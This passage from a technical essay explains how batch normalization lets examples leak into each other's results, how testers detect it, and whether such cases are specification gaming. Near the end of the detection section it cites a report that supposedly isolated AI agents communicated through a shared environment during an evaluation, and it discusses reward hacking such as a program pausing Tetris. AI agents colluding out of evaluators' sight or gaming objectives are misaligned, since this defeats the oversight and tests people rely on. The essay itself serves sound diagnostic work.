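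### Comparing modes and regrouping examples

A model that relies on BN leakage should perform better with batch statistics than with population statistics. This comparison revealed leakage in the surgical models, but a large gap between the two modes can also occur without leakage.

Wu and Johnson give an extreme example from RetinaNet, an object detector whose final layers process image features at five scales. They normalized all five scales together in training. The detector scored 39.1 when inference used one set of population statistics for all the scales, and 2.1 when it used a separate set for each. A leak can't explain the lower score, because the detector reached 39.1 without batch statistics.

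Population statistics may also be out of date. Wu and Johnson trained an image classifier with batches of 8,192. After 30 of 100 epochs, its error was 52.8% with the usual running averages and about 39.4% with statistics recomputed from the current model. Testers should recompute the population statistics before treating a gap as a sign of leakage.

Rivoir and colleagues' tests of other normalizers provide further evidence that a mismatch between training and test normalization can by itself greatly reduce accuracy. In phase recognition, they tested a BN variant that normalizes each time step separately, so that later frames can't affect earlier ones. With one clip per batch, its accuracy was 62.7%, barely above ordinary BN's 59.7%. This variant normalizes every frame by itself during training, but not at test time. Instance normalization, which does so in both training and testing, reached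 88.5%. Removing access to later frames therefore raised accuracy substantially only when training and testing also used the same normalization.

Testers can separate the two faults by leaving BN in training mode and changing which examples share a batch. If batch statistics help with any representative batch, the model probably just depends on the normalization it had in training. If they help only when the batch contains related examples, as with Wu and Johnson's paired classes, a leak is more likely.

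Shuffling examples between groups during training shows whether the model learned from the grouping. If it did, shuffling should raise the training loss by making the task harder, while test results should stay the same or improve. Shuffling removed the abnormally low loss seen with small expert-choice groups. If shuffling improves test results without raising the training loss, unrepresentative batches are a better explanation than leakage.

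This test takes a lot of compute because it requires a second training run. It also needs unrelated examples to shuffle with, which a batch made from a single recording doesn't have. Shuffling weakens a leak but doesn't always remove it, since some related examples may still end up together.

### Tracing gradients

A gradient measures how much an output would change if an input changed slightly, so it can show which inputs an output depends on. Karpathy's recipe is to sum the outputs for example i, compute the gradient of that sum with respect to every input in the batch, and check that only input i has a non-zero gradient. The same method can check that a model doesn't use future inputs, because the gradient of a prediction at time t should be zero for all later inputs.

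Lightning Bolts' *Monitoring Callbacks*, the documentation for tools that extend the PyTorch Lightning training library, describes an automatic version of this check that runs before training. If it finds a nonzero gradient where there should be none, it displays the warning "Your model is mixing data across the batch dimension."

Take a batch of three examples with one value each: 2, 4 and 6. For BN with γ = 1, β = 0 and ε ignored, the effect of input j on output i is

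∂x̂_i/∂x_j = (1/σ_B) · (δ_ij − 1/m − x̂_i · x̂_j/m)

where δ_ij is 1 if i and j are the same example and 0 otherwise. Here m = 3 and σ_B is about 1.63. The value 4 is equal to the mean, so its normalized value x̂₂ is 0 and the last term disappears. Its own gradient is (1 − 1/3)/1.63, or about 0.41. The gradient for each of the other two inputs is (−1/3)/1.63, or about −0.20. Raising the 6 to 6.3 would therefore lower the middle output by about 0.06.

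The table applies the same test to the middle output of four operations.

| Operation | Gradient for the 2 | Gradient for the 4 | Gradient for the 6 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double every value | 0 | 2 | 0 | Correct pass |
| BN in training mode | −0.20 | 0.41 | −0.20 | Mixing detected |
| BN in evaluation mode, with a population standard deviation of 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | Correct pass |
| Keep the two largest values and replace the other with 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Mixing missed |

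The last operation resembles an expert that takes the two highest-scoring tokens. A slight change to the 2 doesn't affect the middle output, but if the 2 became a 5, the 4 would no longer be among the two largest values and its output would fall from 4 to 0. Gradients describe only slight changes, so they can miss competition for experts. They also don't detect differences in the order of addition, because gradient formulas ignore rounding.

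Batch size also affects whether gradients reveal leakage. In a batch of two examples with different values, BN always turns the smaller value into −1 and the larger into +1. Changing either value slightly leaves these outputs the same, so the gradient of one example's output with respect to the other's value is almost zero, even though the other value determines which output the example gets.

The test also has to run in training mode to detect leakage through BN. TylerYep's *Model Verification in Trainer*, a request to add this check to PyTorch Lightning, proposes code that first switches the model to evaluation mode. The check can then find programming errors without reporting every BN layer, but it misses the dependence that affected the surgical models. In training mode, a gradient from an early prediction to a later frame would have revealed the leakage route. Such a gradient can appear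 before any training, so it doesn't show that a trained model relies on that route.

These checks were designed mainly to find programming errors, and sources disagree about how noticeable such errors are. Lightning Bolts warns that a small mistake in rearranging data can stop training from making progress, whereas Karpathy expects the network to train fairly well anyway. The published examples support both views. TylerYep's faulty model joins four small images into a larger one, rotates it and cuts it up again, so each example contains pixels from all four, but training still begins smoothly.

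In *3 Simple Tricks That Will Change the Way You Debug PyTorch* (Wälchli, 2020), a handwritten-digit classifier computed its final probabilities across the batch instead of across the ten digits. Its loss stayed at 2.3, about what a model gets by giving every digit the same probability. The loss probably did not improve because no layer came after the error to compensate for it, as later layers can learn to do when samples are mixed at the input.

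### Following each user's data

The 2025 check by Küchler and colleagues uses labels instead of gradients. It assigns a number to each user and tracks those numbers through every operation in a model file. For each intermediate value, it stores the lowest and highest numbers of the users whose data could have influenced that value. If the two numbers differ, more than one user's data could have influenced it. Storing two numbers instead of a full list of users keeps the record small even for large batches.

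In the batch of three, the inputs start with the labels (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3). Doubling the second input leaves its label at (2, 2). A mean over all three gets the label (1, 3), from the lowest and highest numbers involved. Anything computed from that mean also gets the label (1, 3), so the check flags batch normalization with batch statistics. The model's weights have a neutral label that doesn't affect the labels of values computed with them.

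The check also tracks data that influences a choice, so in principle it can detect the competition that the gradient test missed, provided it has a suitable rule for that operation. A passing result applies to every input of the tested size, unlike results from the other tests, which cover only the inputs tried. Even the most complex models in Küchler and colleagues' survey took less than 30 minutes to check.

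A flag is weaker evidence than a pass because it shows only that one user's data might influence another's result. It doesn't show how strong that influence would be or whether anyone could recover anything from it.

The guarantee also has several limits:

- It applies only to the input sizes that the tester checked, so an operator has to check every size that will be used.
- The tool reads models in ONNX, a common exchange format, and needs a rule for every operation in the file. It can't yet handle models whose array sizes depend on the data.
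- It assumes that the compiler and the server work correctly, and it ignores timing. Differences in the order of addition arise after the stage that it examines.
- It checks the model that an operator will run. A BN network that learned a shortcut in training can pass, because its finished version uses population statistics.

These tests also cannot reveal leakage that happens outside a model's computation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt that the evaluator METR published in August 2026, found that supposedly isolated AI agents had communicated through a shared software environment during an evaluation.

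### Why a good score is only a clue

An unexpectedly low loss or high score is often the first sign of a leak. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) describes such a case outside batching. After language models began to do suspiciously well on the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of common-sense reasoning, researchers examined the test more closely and found more shortcuts than its designers had expected.

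Good scores can have causes other than leakage, such as better data, a better model or luck. Suppose one training run in 20 has a leak, and an unexpected drop in loss occurs in 60% of runs with a leak and 5% of runs without one. Among 1,000 runs, the drop would occur in 30 with a leak and about 48 without. Even though a leak makes the drop 12 times as likely, fewer than 40% of the runs with the drop would have a leak. These rates are invented to illustrate why a suspicious result should be followed by a test that removes the suspected channel.

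A score proves leakage only if no model could reach it without leaked information, as in Rivoir and colleagues' toy task. Nobody knows how low the error can go without leakage when forecasting a surgeon's next instrument, so a low error on that task could not prove a leak by itself.

Geirhos and colleagues recommend testing baselines that lack information the task should require, such as a system that answers questions about a film without access to it, because these baselines can be surprisingly strong. A similar test for batch leakage would replace one example with a blank and check whether the model still predicts the original example's label better than chance. Success would show that the model got the answer from somewhere else, such as the rest of the batch.

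A poor score does not rule out a leak either, since the surgical models did badly in the fair test.

### Are these cases specification gaming?

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines the term as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". In one example, a robot arm had to stack a red block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so the arm turned the block over instead of stacking it.

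Several of the batch cases fit this definition well. The surgical models met their literal objective, a low training error, without gaining the intended ability to forecast from past frames. MoCo's unshuffled network also met its literal objective without the intended outcome, and the small expert-choice groups probably led to the same result.

Researchers rightly put "cheating" in quotation marks, because these networks had no intention to deceive anyone. A network that learns through BN doesn't know that a frame comes from the future or that a rule forbids its use. Geirhos and colleagues warn against explaining a result by high-level abilities when a shortcut explains it adequately. The same caution applies to motives, because gradient descent on a useful signal is enough to explain these cases.

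Another objection is that the setup was faulty. The designers wanted forecasts from past frames but ran a program that used later ones. It may seem unfair to say that a model gamed a task when its designers gave it the answer by mistake.

Neither objection excludes the cases under Krakovna and colleagues' definition of specification gaming, which does not mention intent and covers faults in the training environment as well as in the reward. One of their examples is a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk but exploited a simulator bug by hooking its legs together and sliding along the ground. They attribute such failures to assumptions that may never have occurred to the designer. One such assumption is that a model processes each example separately.

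The objections are more useful for choosing a remedy. Krakovna and colleagues blame the specification rather than the learning algorithm. Changing the normalizer or the groups removes the wrong incentive, whereas a better learning algorithm might exploit that incentive more effectively.

Geirhos and colleagues' idea of shortcut learning raises fewer questions about motives. They define a shortcut as a decision rule that works on test data resembling the training data but fails under different conditions. In their example, a network trained to tell stars from moons learned their positions instead of their shapes, because each shape always appeared in particular corners of the training images. They also classify "reward hacking" by agents as shortcut learning, as when a program paused Tetris to avoid losing.

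Batch leakage fits this idea if the whole batch counts as the input, since a network with BN in training mode computes its outputs from the whole batch. The surgical models did well on test clips arranged like the training batches, which are similar inputs in this sense. They failed on ordinary test videos, where frames arrive one at a time, which is a different kind of input. If each video counted as the input instead, this failure would mean the models hadn't learned a rule that works on similar data, because the test videos came from the same hospital collection as the training videos.

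The other cases fit less well as examples of specification gaming or shortcut learning. Rounding differences in serving are neither, because they don't help the model achieve any objective. When one user recovers another's text, the attacker exploits the system and the model has learned nothing new. Training on packed documents that repeat one another does reward copying, but whether copying is a shortcut depends on whether the designers wanted the model to use related text.

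Whether elimination on balanced batches games a benchmark depends on a similar judgement about what the score should measure. Geirhos and colleagues write that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder". Krakovna and colleagues say that undesirable loopholes and welcome new solutions lie on a spectrum, with no objective way to tell them apart. A test can show that one example affected another, but the designers have to state whether they allowed that influence.
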